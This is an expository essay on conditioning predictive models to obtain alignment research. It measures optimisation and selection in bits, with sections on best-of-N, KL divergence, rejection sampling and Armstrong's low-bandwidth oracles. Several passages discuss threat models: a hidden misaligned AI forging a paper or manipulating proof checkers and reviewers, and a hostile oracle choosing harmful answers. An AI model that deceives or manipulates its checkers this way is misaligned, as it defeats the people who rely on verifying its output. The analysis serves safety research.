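# Bits of optimisation and how much improvement a predictor can safely supply

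## Predictors, conditions and bits: the concepts needed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and researchers have no agreed solution for systems much more capable than people. One proposal is to use a predictive model to produce alignment research. A user tells the model that a good paper on alignment exists, reads the paper that the model predicts, and uses its ideas. The proposal is attractive because an accurate prediction of a good paper is itself a good paper. However, such a paper may be very unlikely to appear, and an unlikely request can lead the model to assign more probability to odd explanations for it. Researchers measure this unlikelihood in bits, where each bit is a halving of probability, and they use the same unit to measure how much a method raises the chance of a good outcome.

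*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, gives the plainest version of the proposal. The user writes documents that would exist if the wanted events had happened. For a world that had agreed to cooperate on alignment, these would be invented press statements, news articles and research publications. The user puts them at the start of the prompt, adds a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and lets the model write the rest. A stricter version specifies a published solution that several named and trusted researchers have approved with high confidence. The method produces only text, so a treaty in the predicted world binds nobody in the real one, and the user does not gain the predicted researchers' tacit skill. However, those researchers only need to write a solution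 down, even if they do so too late to save themselves.

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes a more ambitious prompt, in which humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of its economic output on alignment for the next two thousand years. Around the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook with proofs, and others spend a century checking it by machine and by hand. The prompt ends where the textbook begins.

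### What a predictor is

In this literature, a predictor is an idealised model that only estimates which observations are likely, given the information its user supplies. It has no aims of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest treatment of the proposal, adds that a predictor must be myopic. This means it makes each prediction as accurate as it can, even when a less accurate one would make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor would not try to redirect the world's computers to improve its predictions, though it might well describe an agent doing so if it were predicting such an agent.

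The picture comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report in which Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera is the whole process by which events affect what people put on the internet, and a developer then collects, filters and cuts that material into the word fragments the model trains on. The predictor also needs some model of the world behind the camera, because things out of view can affect what comes into view later.

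This is a demanding idealisation. james.lucassen and evhub assume that the model is as competent and generalises as far as the task requires, and that its only objective is the accuracy of its current prediction. To rule out some awkward hypotheses, they also stipulate that the model ignores the possibility that aliens might be simulating the world it predicts, and that it assumes no human will read the output of any copy of itself inside that world. Jermyn concedes that most of the exciting uses lose their value if the model stops being a good model of the world under unusual conditions. How closely real language models resemble a predictor is a separate, empirical question.

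### Conditions, and what one can condition on

A condition is an observation that the user tells the predictor to take as given before it predicts. A prompt is the familiar case: it amounts to the instruction "assume that this text turned up in your data; what comes next?" The probability calculus gives the operation an exact meaning. The probability of a hypothesis H conditional on evidence E, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), is

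P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that E has some probability to begin with. One can picture the predictor as holding a large collection of possible worlds, each with a weight. Conditioning throws out every world in which the observation does not occur and scales up the weights of those that remain. These are worlds in the model's beliefs, so the result depends on what the model knows.

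A condition therefore changes what the model infers about the past as well as the future. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly already in the ground yesterday. The model infers this because the treasure was already there in nearly all the worlds that satisfy the condition, not because tomorrow's digging put it there. Their other example shows that the inference also depends on background knowledge. If a user conditions on Evan Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he has gone home to his family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer an earthquake, since even a very good predictor would not have foreseen one.

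The proposal depends on this backward inference. A user can condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for a report dated a year later, and the model has to fill in the year of work between. But the model fills it in with whatever histories best explain the observation, and these may not be the ones the user had in mind.

The user also cannot condition directly on the facts themselves. The standard example, from the ARC report, is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the picture never changes. A predictor of camera images can be conditioned on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "there is a diamond in the vault". Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what is observed an observation conditional, and they hold that a user can condition on facts only through observations that imply them.

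For an alignment paper, there is a wide gap between the fact that it solves the problem and the observation that it has a certain title, which is only weak evidence of a solution. Hubinger and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a paper with that title would contain. When they put the words "ARC Technical Report" before the title, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The second text looks more like what the user wanted, but the condition only ensured that the document would claim to solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the text was the model's best attempt.

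The natural remedy is to add observations, such as that the textbook was online on several different days, that it did not first appear on April 1, that reliable newspapers covered it, and that alignment researchers cryptographically signed statements endorsing it. Each addition rules out some of the worlds in which the textbook is a joke or a piece of fiction. But even together they do not guarantee that the textbook is genuine, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could arrange them all. Jermyn raises this problem for a prompt in which a fictional researcher's proofs have passed several machine checkers and human reviewers, since an AI that had taken over the predicted world could have manipulated both. He proposes asking for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. That helps when there are proofs to check, but much alignment research does not consist of proofs.

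### Probability in bits

More observations also make a stricter request, and bits measure how strict. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and that outcome is one bit away. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4 and are two bits away, and ten heads in a row, at 1/1,024, are ten bits away. In general an event of probability c lies

b = −log2(c)

bits away, which is the number of times one must halve 1 to get down to c. The number need not be whole: a chance of 1 in 100 is about 6.6 bits, and 1 in a million is about 19.9. Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, uses a lottery in which a player must match six balls out of seventy. A single ticket has 1 chance in 131,115,985, which comes to just under 27 bits.

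The logarithm is there for convenience. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Three heads (three bits) followed by seven more (seven bits) make ten bits. When events are not independent, adding their separate bits gives the wrong total. Suppose each of three researchers endorses one paper in eight. Three endorsements of the same paper would amount to nine bits if their judgements were unrelated, but only three bits if the researchers always agreed, since the second and third endorsements would add nothing to the first. Calculating the bits for each new observation from its probability given the earlier ones always produces the correct total.

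The key quantity in the proposal is the default probability, c, which is the chance that the wanted outcome comes about with no intervention and without a hidden, misaligned AI arranging it. If a good alignment paper has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing this way, a user who conditions on its appearance asks the predictor for 5 bits of optimisation. If the chance is 1 in a million, the user asks for about 20 bits. A weak condition takes few bits but improves the result little. For example, conditioning only on a paper's ambitious title takes just a few bits, because anybody can type one, and most papers with that title are no use.

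### Bayes' rule in odds form

What remains is a way to work out which explanation of an observation the predictor will favour. Bayes' rule does this most simply when one states it in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a horse at odds of 7 to 5 on winning has 7 chances in 12. The rule is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio,

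where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A jar holds 1,023 fair coins and one with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin without looking at it, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. Before the flips, the odds that this was the two-headed coin were 1 to 1,023. The two-headed coin always gives ten heads, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. The new odds are 1,024 to 1,023, very slightly better than even. After only five heads they would have been 32 to 1,023, about a 3% chance. If the jar had held a million fair coins, ten heads would have left the chance of the two-headed one at about 0.1%.

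Taking logarithms turns the rule into addition, as Arbital's online mathematics explainer *Bayes' rule* shows. The starting odds in bits plus the evidence in bits equal the final odds in bits. For the jar, that is roughly −10 + 10 = 0, and zero bits means even odds. In Yudkowsky's lottery, a ticket's starting odds of winning are about −27 bits, so about 27 bits of evidence give the player only an even chance of holding the winner.

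The two uses of "bit", for improbability and for odds, are closely related but not identical, and readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about this in the comments. An event with an even chance has an improbability of 1 bit, but the odds against it are 0 bits. The difference nearly disappears for rare events. At 1 chance in 1,024, the improbability is 10 bits and the odds against are 9.999 bits.

A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, which is an improbability of ten bits. Ten heads in a row are therefore ten bits of evidence for a coin that always lands heads over a fair one. In general, an observation that is improbable on the ordinary explanation favours any rival explanation that makes it certain, by the full amount of that improbability. A user who asks a predictor for an improbable paper hopes that the ordinary explanation, capable people doing good work,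 will still be the likely one. This raises the questions of how many bits the user can ask for before the answer stops being trustworthy and, if that number is small, how much the method can do for people whose chance of success was very low to begin with.

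## Measuring optimisation in bits

Both questions call for a measure of how much a method improves the chance of a good paper. The usual measure comes from two blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He wanted to compare car designers, chess programs and natural selection by what they achieve, without having to examine how they work. He credits a process with more optimisation when a random process would be less likely to achieve something equally good.

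### Yudkowsky's definition

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the person or process doing the optimising.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, including that outcome itself.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done equally well or better.
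4. Take −log2 of that chance, which gives the optimisation power in bits.

A result that only one in a million random picks would match therefore counts as about 20 bits of optimisation. As a smaller example, suppose a funder can commission one of eight papers and ranks them from best to worst without ties.

| Paper obtained | Papers at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
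| Second | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| Third | 3 of 8 | 1.4 bits |
| Fourth | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

If the top two papers tied, getting either would count as two bits of optimisation, because two of the eight papers would be at least as good as the one obtained.

Yudkowsky's second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), explains that the measure uses a logarithm because most optimised things are so improbable that the raw fraction is unwieldy. Matching a Shakespeare play by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries. Something with a high score can still be improved. Yudkowsky points out that a few arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a faster and safer car, but nearly all the others would not make a vehicle at all.

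Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. Where some are likelier than others, one adds up their probabilities instead, and the score of an outcome x becomes

OP(x) = −log2(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, uses this version. If the funder's usual procedure picks the best paper one time in 64, getting that paper counts as six bits of optimisation instead of three.

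### Bits asked for and bits gained

For the proposal to get alignment research from a predictor, we need to distinguish only two outcomes, success (a good paper appears) and failure (it does not). Failure counts as zero bits because every outcome is at least as good as failure. Success counts as −log2(c) bits, where c is the default probability of success. This is also the number of bits a user asks for by conditioning on success.

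That number describes an outcome. A user has to choose a method, and a method may fail. If the method raises the chance of real success from c to s, the bits gained are

log2(s/c),

which is the number of times the method doubles the chance. Suppose that a user asks for ten bits, a default chance of 1 in 1,024. If the paper that comes back is good only one time in four, the user has gained eight bits. To gain all ten, the method would have to succeed every time.

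No method can gain more than −log2(c) bits, because s cannot exceed 1. This limit falls as the default chance of success rises, from 3.3 bits at 10% to one bit at 50%. A method that makes success less likely has a negative gain.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead scores actions by averaging the scores of the outcomes they may lead to. With only two outcomes, the average is s × −log2(c). The two scores can differ widely. A method that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32 gains five bits, but its average score is only 1/32 × 10, or about 0.3 bits, because 31 attempts in 32 fail and score zero.

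Averaging also credits a method for successes that would have happened anyway. If the default chance of success is 10% and a method doesn't change it, the average score is still a third of a bit, while the bits gained are zero. The bits gained are therefore a better measure of what a method adds.

### Probability and log-odds

One can also count doublings of the odds of success instead of doublings of its probability. The gain in log-odds is

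log2[(s/(1−s)) / (c/(1−c))] = log2(s/c) + log2((1−c)/(1−s)).

The first term on the right is the number of bits gained. The second is the number of times the method halves the chance of failure. A method that raises the chance of success from 10% to 90% multiplies it by nine, which is 3.17 bits, and divides the chance of failure by nine, which is another 3.17 bits. The odds go from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour, a factor of 81, or 6.34 bits.

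| Change in the chance of success | Bits gained | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| 10% to 90% | 3.17 | 6.34 |
| 50% to 99% | 0.99 | 6.63 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.14 | 3.46 |

The bits gained and the log-odds figure nearly agree when success is rare both before and after optimisation, because the chance of failure hardly changes. They diverge as success becomes likely. Cutting a failure rate from 10% to 1% is a substantial improvement, but only the log-odds figure reflects that. The argument about predictors mostly concerns small default probabilities, but anyone comparing figures from different writers has to check which kind of bit each writer means.

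Yudkowsky used log-odds in 2022, when he argued that humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. He suggested that people judge their work by how much "dignity" it adds, measured by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival adds one bit. His example was a doubling "from 0% to 0%", which makes sense if both figures are rounded. A doubling is worth one bit only when the chances are small. Going from 25% to 50% adds 1.6 bits of log-odds.

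He offered the scale partly to help morale, since people whose work makes no visible difference to the probability can still see that they have added a bit. But the scale is a poor guide to what the work is worth. Doubling a chance of 1 in a million adds one chance in a million of survival, whereas doubling a chance of 25% adds 25 percentage points. Somebody who cares only about survival should much prefer the second, although the two are close to equal in bits. The bits gained by a method have the same limitation, because they express a ratio, and how much good that ratio does depends on the starting probability.

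### How much better the outcome is

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that will either save the world or destroy it. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into the right one takes one bit of optimisation. Winning his six-ball lottery takes nearly 27 bits, because the number of bits depends on how narrow the target is and not on the stakes.

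Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, describes a less extreme case. Two optimisers reach outcomes of equal value, and the same share of possible outcomes would have been at least as good for each. The ranking therefore gives them the same score. But one of them missed outcomes that were enormously better, so the other seems to have done the better job. If the difference lay among the worse outcomes instead, one might be more impressed by the optimiser that avoided the greater disaster.

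To account for such differences, we need utilities, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a good measure should give the same answer if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by ten.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways of using utilities. The first replaces the share of probability in Yudkowsky's measure with a share of expected utility. Where u is the utility of an outcome, w is the worst outcome and p is the default distribution, the score is

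−log2[ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y ].

The second is John Wentworth's. He turns utilities into probabilities by making each outcome twice as probable for every extra unit of utility:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y).

One then imagines a code that uses short descriptions for outcomes that are probable under q, and hence for good ones. If an action leads to outcomes with distribution p_a, the average length of a description in bits is

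log2(Σ 2^u(y)) − (expected utility under p_a).

The first term is the same for every action, so each unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit.

These measures behave differently even in a small example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default. In the "close second" version, the outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10. In the "poor second" version, they have utilities 0, 1 and 10. Wentworth's figures below are the bits saved relative to a random pick.

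| Measure | Best outcome, close second | Best outcome, poor second | Middle outcome, close second | Middle outcome, poor second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Share of expected utility | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Wentworth's description length | 3.67 | 6.33 | 2.67 | −2.67 |

Measuring by ranking gives the same result in both versions. Only Wentworth's measure assigns more bits to the middle outcome when it is nearly as good as the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked beyond rankings because of the intuition that a measure should do this. The share of expected utility gives the middle outcome zero bits in both versions, because the worst outcome contributes no expected utility and the other two together supply all of it. It also assigns fewer bits to the best outcome when that outcome is far better than the rest, because the best outcome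 then supplies most of the expected utility by default.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the share of expected utility for a different reason, because it depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. The post says that adding an imaginary disaster can make the score as low as one likes, but the formula does not support this. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 to the "poor second" version raises the score for the best outcome from 0.14 bits to 1.58. The real outcomes now differ so little compared with their distance from the disaster that the measure nearly reverts to Yudkowsky's ranking. The objection is still a good one, because an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

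Wentworth's measure fails for a simpler reason. Multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the bits saved by ten, so measuring in "bits" adds nothing to expected utility.

Altair also tried dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the absolute value of expected utility. He wanted an optimiser of constant power to produce exponential growth, and this ratio has that property. But the ratio depends on where the zero of utility is set, and it goes to infinity as expected utility approaches zero. Altair suggested that a process with no resources has a natural utility of zero, though this gives utility more structure than the standard theory does.

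When there are only two outcomes, much of this difficulty lies in deciding what counts as success. A user who demands a complete solution to alignment asks for more bits than one who would accept useful progress, but the user cannot tell from the number of bits whether the stricter demand was worth making.

### What the default is

All of these scores except Wentworth's depend on the default distribution, and Yudkowsky's posts use more than one. One default is all arrangements of roughly 10^29 atoms, among which a Corolla is extremely improbable. Yudkowsky also considers rearranging only the parts of the car's air conditioner, which have thousands of possible configurations. If one configuration in 4,096 worked, a working air conditioner would represent 12 bits. Both measurements are correct relative to their defaults.

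People often adopt a much more demanding default without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that a solution people find effortlessly does not seem improbable to them, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He thinks people said that AI had made no progress partly because they measured programs against what any person would find obvious, and by that standard the programs seemed worse than useless.

*[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) reproduces a summary from the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, that defines the default as the world without the optimising process. Altair found this hard to make precise. One could remove the matter that makes up the optimiser, leave it in place but inactive, or suppose that it never existed. Any of these is easy enough to imagine for a program in a box, but it is not clear what they would mean for evolution or a forest fire.

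A commenter on Altair's post proposed setting the default by replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, one would treat every signal it could send as equally likely and work out the resulting spread of futures. This separates skill from physical strength, so a paralysed person does not score lower for being unable to raise an arm. Altair replied that random output can be very destructive. A car with random steering and acceleration hits things, so if random driving were the default, a parked car would score bits of optimisation for avoiding collisions.

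Some commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had more basic worries. One said that the more an observer knows about how an optimiser works, the less surprising its success becomes, so to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. The reply was that the measure concerns the surprise of an observer who believes no optimiser is present, and knowing about the optimiser does not reduce that surprise. Another commenter pointed out that the measure then depends mostly on the default distribution. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but writing down a distribution that reflects this requires already knowing what makes the task hard.

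When a predictor is used to obtain research, the default has a reasonably clear meaning, which is the world with no intervention and no hidden AI manipulating events. The chance of a good paper in that world is still a matter of judgement. If one researcher puts it at 1 in 32 and another at 1 in 1,024, they differ by five bits over how much a user is asking for and over how much any given method gains, even if they agree on the method's chance of success. They can still agree on how methods compare, because the default cancels out. If two methods give success chances of s1 and s2, the difference between their gains is log2(s1/s2).

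### Luck

Yudkowsky's measure assesses a single result, so a lucky result can score as high as a skilful one. A lottery winner who wanted to win scores nearly 27 bits without any skill. A funder who picked one of the eight papers at random would average about 1.1 bits, because a random pick can score above zero but never below it.

Yudkowsky claims that a highly optimised event is strong evidence for a process that produces such events. A commenter on the same post objected that the number of bits gives only the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser, while the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the actual result with one. If any optimiser would certainly have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of ten bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The inference therefore needs an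 assumption about how well an optimiser would do. The commenter allowed that it works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits.

An observer can also inflate the number of bits by choosing the preferences after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2^30, so it counts as 30 bits of optimisation if the observer posits a mind that wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky allows an observer to posit a mind with certain preferences only if doing so shortens the total description of events, including the description of the preferences. Describing a preference for 30 arbitrary flips takes as much space as listing the flips, so it fails this test. A coin that always lands heads fails too, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than an account of what the coin wants.

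Assessing a plan instead of its result reduces the role of luck. Yudkowsky suggests asking what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. This requires a utility function and a set of probabilities that the observer trusts. If the planner has better probabilities than the observer, the observer will underrate the plan. The main sign of this is that the planner keeps doing better than the observer expected.

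Similarly, the bits gained don't depend on whether one attempt was lucky, because s is the chance that a method succeeds. But someone still has to estimate s, and a single good paper is weak evidence about it. Nobody can rerun history to find out how often the same request would have produced a good paper.

### Effort, and Armstrong's objections

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves the resources used to reach a result out of his measure of optimisation power. In *Optimization*, he suggests measuring intelligence separately, by dividing optimisation power by those resources. By that standard he calls evolution stupid. It has produced a butterfly, which human engineers have not, but it took vast amounts of time and material. One of the post's first commenters pointed out that if optimisation power ignores resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and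 picks the top one.

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, raised two further objections. He thought the definition was not fully rigorous, since it was unclear what a million random tries meant. He also objected that it measures how hard a solution is to find and ignores how good it is. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He wondered whether one could instead reverse the measures he had proposed for keeping an AI's impact small, and use them to detect large departures from the status quo.

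Several commenters accepted Armstrong's description but denied that it was a fault. One argued that if a solution is far harder to find but barely better, the world does not allow much improvement in that direction, and the measure is right to show it. Another gave an example in which all solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach that half, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. These arguments support bits as a measure of difficulty, but they also support Armstrong's practical point. Someone who wants to know how much an AI could change the world needs to know how value rises with rank, as well as how many bits the AI supplies.

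Returning to exhaustive search, one participant in the thread argued that Yudkowsky's definition gives this brainless algorithm an absurdly high score. Another participant replied that the definition scores only outcomes a system actually achieves, so an exhaustive search that would take centuries scores zero if somebody is going to smash the machine in a year. The critic largely accepted this, but noted that ten minutes and ten years of search would earn different scores, so the time limit has to be stated somewhere. The two nearly agreed on a narrower reading, in which a complete system, including its code, hardware and power supply, has a score but an algorithm alone does not.

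That reading does not help with another commenter's objection, which compares two tasks. The first is subtraction, in which a program receives x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z. The second is a problem known as SAT, in which the program receives a logical formula and must find values for its variables that make the formula true or false, as required. Nobody has an efficient general method for SAT. But if the problem sizes are chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both tasks, a pocket calculator scores as many bits as a machine that could solve hard SAT problems.

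The objection is sound if bits are meant to measure sophistication. For judging a way of getting a good alignment paper, the method's cleverness matters less than how much it raises the chance of success and what resources it takes. Those resources have to be measured separately, because 20 bits can come from one hard calculation or from picking the best of about a million easy attempts.

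## How many bits a method can buy

Picking the best of many attempts is the easiest method to price. Suppose that a model writes a good alignment paper with probability c, and that a user has it write N papers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If good papers always score above bad ones, the user fails only when all N papers are bad, so

s = 1 − (1 − c)^N.

Each extra paper adds at most c to the chance of success. With N papers, that chance is at most N × c, so the user gains at most log2(N) bits. Gaining ten bits takes at least 1,024 papers, and every further bit doubles the number of papers to write and score.

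| Default chance of a good paper | Chance with the best of 1,024 | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 (5 bits away) | nearly 100% | 5.0 |
| 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) | 63% | 9.3 |
| 1 in 32,768 (15 bits) | 3.1% | 9.98 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (20 bits) | 0.1% | 10.0 |

The method delivers its full ten bits only when success is so unlikely that ten bits are not enough.

Scoring mistakes lower the ceiling further. Suppose one paper in 1,024 is good, and a reviewer passes every good paper and one in 100 bad ones. The bad papers that pass outnumber the good ones by about ten to one, so only 9% of passing papers are good. The user then gains at most 6.5 bits, however many papers the model writes.

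### The KL divergence of best-of-N

The bits gained describe a single event, success. The KL divergence describes how far selection moves the whole distribution of outputs away from the base distribution, which is what the model writes without any selection. For each output, one takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed its probability. One then averages these over the outputs that selection delivers:

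KL = Σ q(x) log2(q(x)/p(x)),

where p is the base distribution and q is the distribution after selection. A small KL divergence means that the selected outputs are mostly things the model might well have written anyway. Quantilizers and KL penalties, two methods of keeping an optimiser close to ordinary behaviour, rely on the same idea.

Papers on language models usually give the KL divergence of best-of-N as ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. At N = 1,024, the formula gives 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits, compared with the nominal 10 bits.

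Some bits are missing because the winner usually falls slightly below the very top of the base outputs. Let u be the share of base outputs that score below a given output. Selection multiplies that output's probability by N × u^(N−1), which reaches N, the full ten bits, only when u = 1. The average of ln(u) over winners is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the factor is ln(N) + (N − 1) × (−1/N), which is the formula. As N grows, the shortfall approaches one nat.

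*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many authors had treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of N samples is the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^N. Because that output can at most double in probability, the true KL divergence can never exceed one bit, but the formula gives 8.6 bits at N = 1,024.

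The formula gives too high a figure when the same output appears repeatedly among the samples. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. With 1,024 samples and no output likelier than one in a billion, that is at most about 0.002 nats. Long free text easily meets that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. Once the best output is likely to appear several times in the batch, further samples hardly change the true figure, but the formula's value keeps growing.

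*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two share a score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and without gaps. If outputs can tie, the formula is still an upper bound as long as selection depends only on the score, as it does when the user breaks ties at random. A real language model's outputs have finite length, so for such a model the formula is only an upper bound, though often a very close one.

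Mroueh's proof also connects the formula to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, because it converts every score into a variable with a standard exponential distribution. For continuous scores, that variable is −ln(1 − u), which is Yudkowsky's optimisation power in nats. The best of 1,024 samples averages 10.8 bits on his measure, while a single random sample averages 1.4 bits by luck alone. There are therefore three defensible figures for the same procedure. It can raise the probability of any one event by at most 10 bits, it shifts the distribution by 8.6 bits, and the average improbability of doing at least as well as the winner is 10.8 bits.

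These figures don't measure how much better the winner is. If the base scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh proves that the average score can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL), with the KL divergence in nats. This limit is 3.4 standard deviations for the best of 1,024 and 5.1 for the best of about a million, so taking about a thousand times as many samples raises it by about half. The same limit applies to any other method with the same KL divergence, however clever the algorithm, but the average could rise further if the base scores had a heavier upper tail.

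Returns diminish even faster if the user only wants to beat an ordinary output. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N samples beats a fresh sample at most N times in N + 1. That limit is 90% for 9 samples, 99% for 99 and 99.9% for 999.

### Conditioning and rejection sampling

When a user conditions on an event of probability c, every outcome consistent with it becomes 1/c times as likely, so the KL divergence is exactly −log2(c) bits. This holds whether or not scores are continuous. Conditioning on "this paper is among the best 1 in 1,024" shifts the distribution by ten bits and always produces such a paper, whereas taking the best of 1,024 samples shifts it by 8.6 bits and produces one 63% of the time.

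No method that guarantees the event can do so with a smaller shift. If a distribution q puts all its probability on outcomes where the event happens, then

KL(q from p) = −log2(c) + KL(q from p given the event).

The last term is zero only if q is the conditional distribution. Any other distribution that guarantees the event gives some qualifying outcomes more probability than the conditional distribution does, which adds to the divergence.

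The simplest way to condition on an event is rejection sampling, which draws from the base distribution, discards the draw if the event did not occur, and tries again. This takes 1/c draws on average, where c is the probability of the event. If each draw takes a minute, a ten-bit condition takes about 17 hours on average, a 20-bit condition two years, and a 30-bit condition two thousand years. More than a third of runs take longer than the average. A user who gives up after N draws is doing best-of-N with a pass-or-fail score.

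A predictor that accepts the condition directly avoids this extra computation. The user supplies the condition as a prompt, and one prediction takes about as long whether the condition had a probability of one in two or one in a billion. A language model writes from beginning to end, so it can take an opening as given, but making it satisfy a condition on the last page requires repeated draws or some other search. The prompts for alignment research therefore put the dates, news reports and endorsements before the paper.

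In exchange for this saving, the user has to rely on the model's estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a good paper has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing and a convincing fake has a 1 in a million chance, but the model estimates the fake's chance at 1 in 1,000. Nobody would notice this error in ordinary use, because it shifts any prediction by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if the user conditions on a paper that must be either good or a convincing fake, the model predicts a fake about half the time.

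### Likely routes to a condition

Conditioning also doesn't change the relative odds of the outcomes that meet the condition, so the user gets the likely ways of meeting it, which need not be the best or the most extreme.

If a user conditions on somebody having a lot of paperclips, the predicted world will usually be one in which that person bought some at a shop. Suppose the default chance of a shopping trip for a thousand paperclips is 1 in 100, and the chance of a machine that turns a city into paperclips is 1 in a million. After conditioning on at least a thousand paperclips, the shopping trip is still 10,000 times as likely as the machine, whereas a search for the outcome with the most paperclips would choose the machine. Conditioning offers less protection as the request becomes more extreme. Conditioning on a trillion paperclips rules out the shopping trip and leaves only stranger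 worlds.

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump shows how a likely way to reach a goal can be a terrible one. The pump is an imaginary device that uses a small time machine to reset time until a specified event happens, in effect performing rejection sampling on the real world. In his story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to end up far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. An explosion was a likelier way to move her that far than a rescue, so the device needed no malice to produce this result. If a rescue had a default chance of 1 in 1,000 and an explosion 1 in 200, the pump would produce explosions five times as often as rescues.

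The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids futures in which anybody presses the button. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button, which satisfies that condition too. The wish could also specify that the mother must be alive, uninjured and so on, but each addition takes more bits and rules out only the bad outcomes that somebody thought of. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to include everything the person making it cares about.

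Conditioning a predictor selects in the same way, although a disaster in its hypothetical world kills nobody. A user who conditions on experts endorsing a paper will get whatever most often earns endorsements, whether that is a correct argument, a persuasive mistake or a forgery by a hidden AI. Best-of-N can do better if the user can score papers reliably, because it selects for good papers among those the model actually writes.

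### Short lists of answers

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a stricter limit on what an AI may supply. His low-bandwidth oracle is an AI that answers a question only by choosing from a short list. If people write k answers in advance and at least one would work, a random choice works with probability at least 1/k. A perfect choice works every time, so the AI's choice adds at most log2(k) bits, which is three bits for a list of eight and ten for a list of 1,024.

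The same limit applies if the AI is hostile. If a random choice from a list of k answers would do serious damage with probability m, the worst possible chooser can raise that to at most k × m. With eight answers and a one-in-a-million chance of damage from a random choice, the risk is at most eight in a million. This holds only if the AI had no influence over how people wrote the list, since otherwise it could have raised m beforehand.

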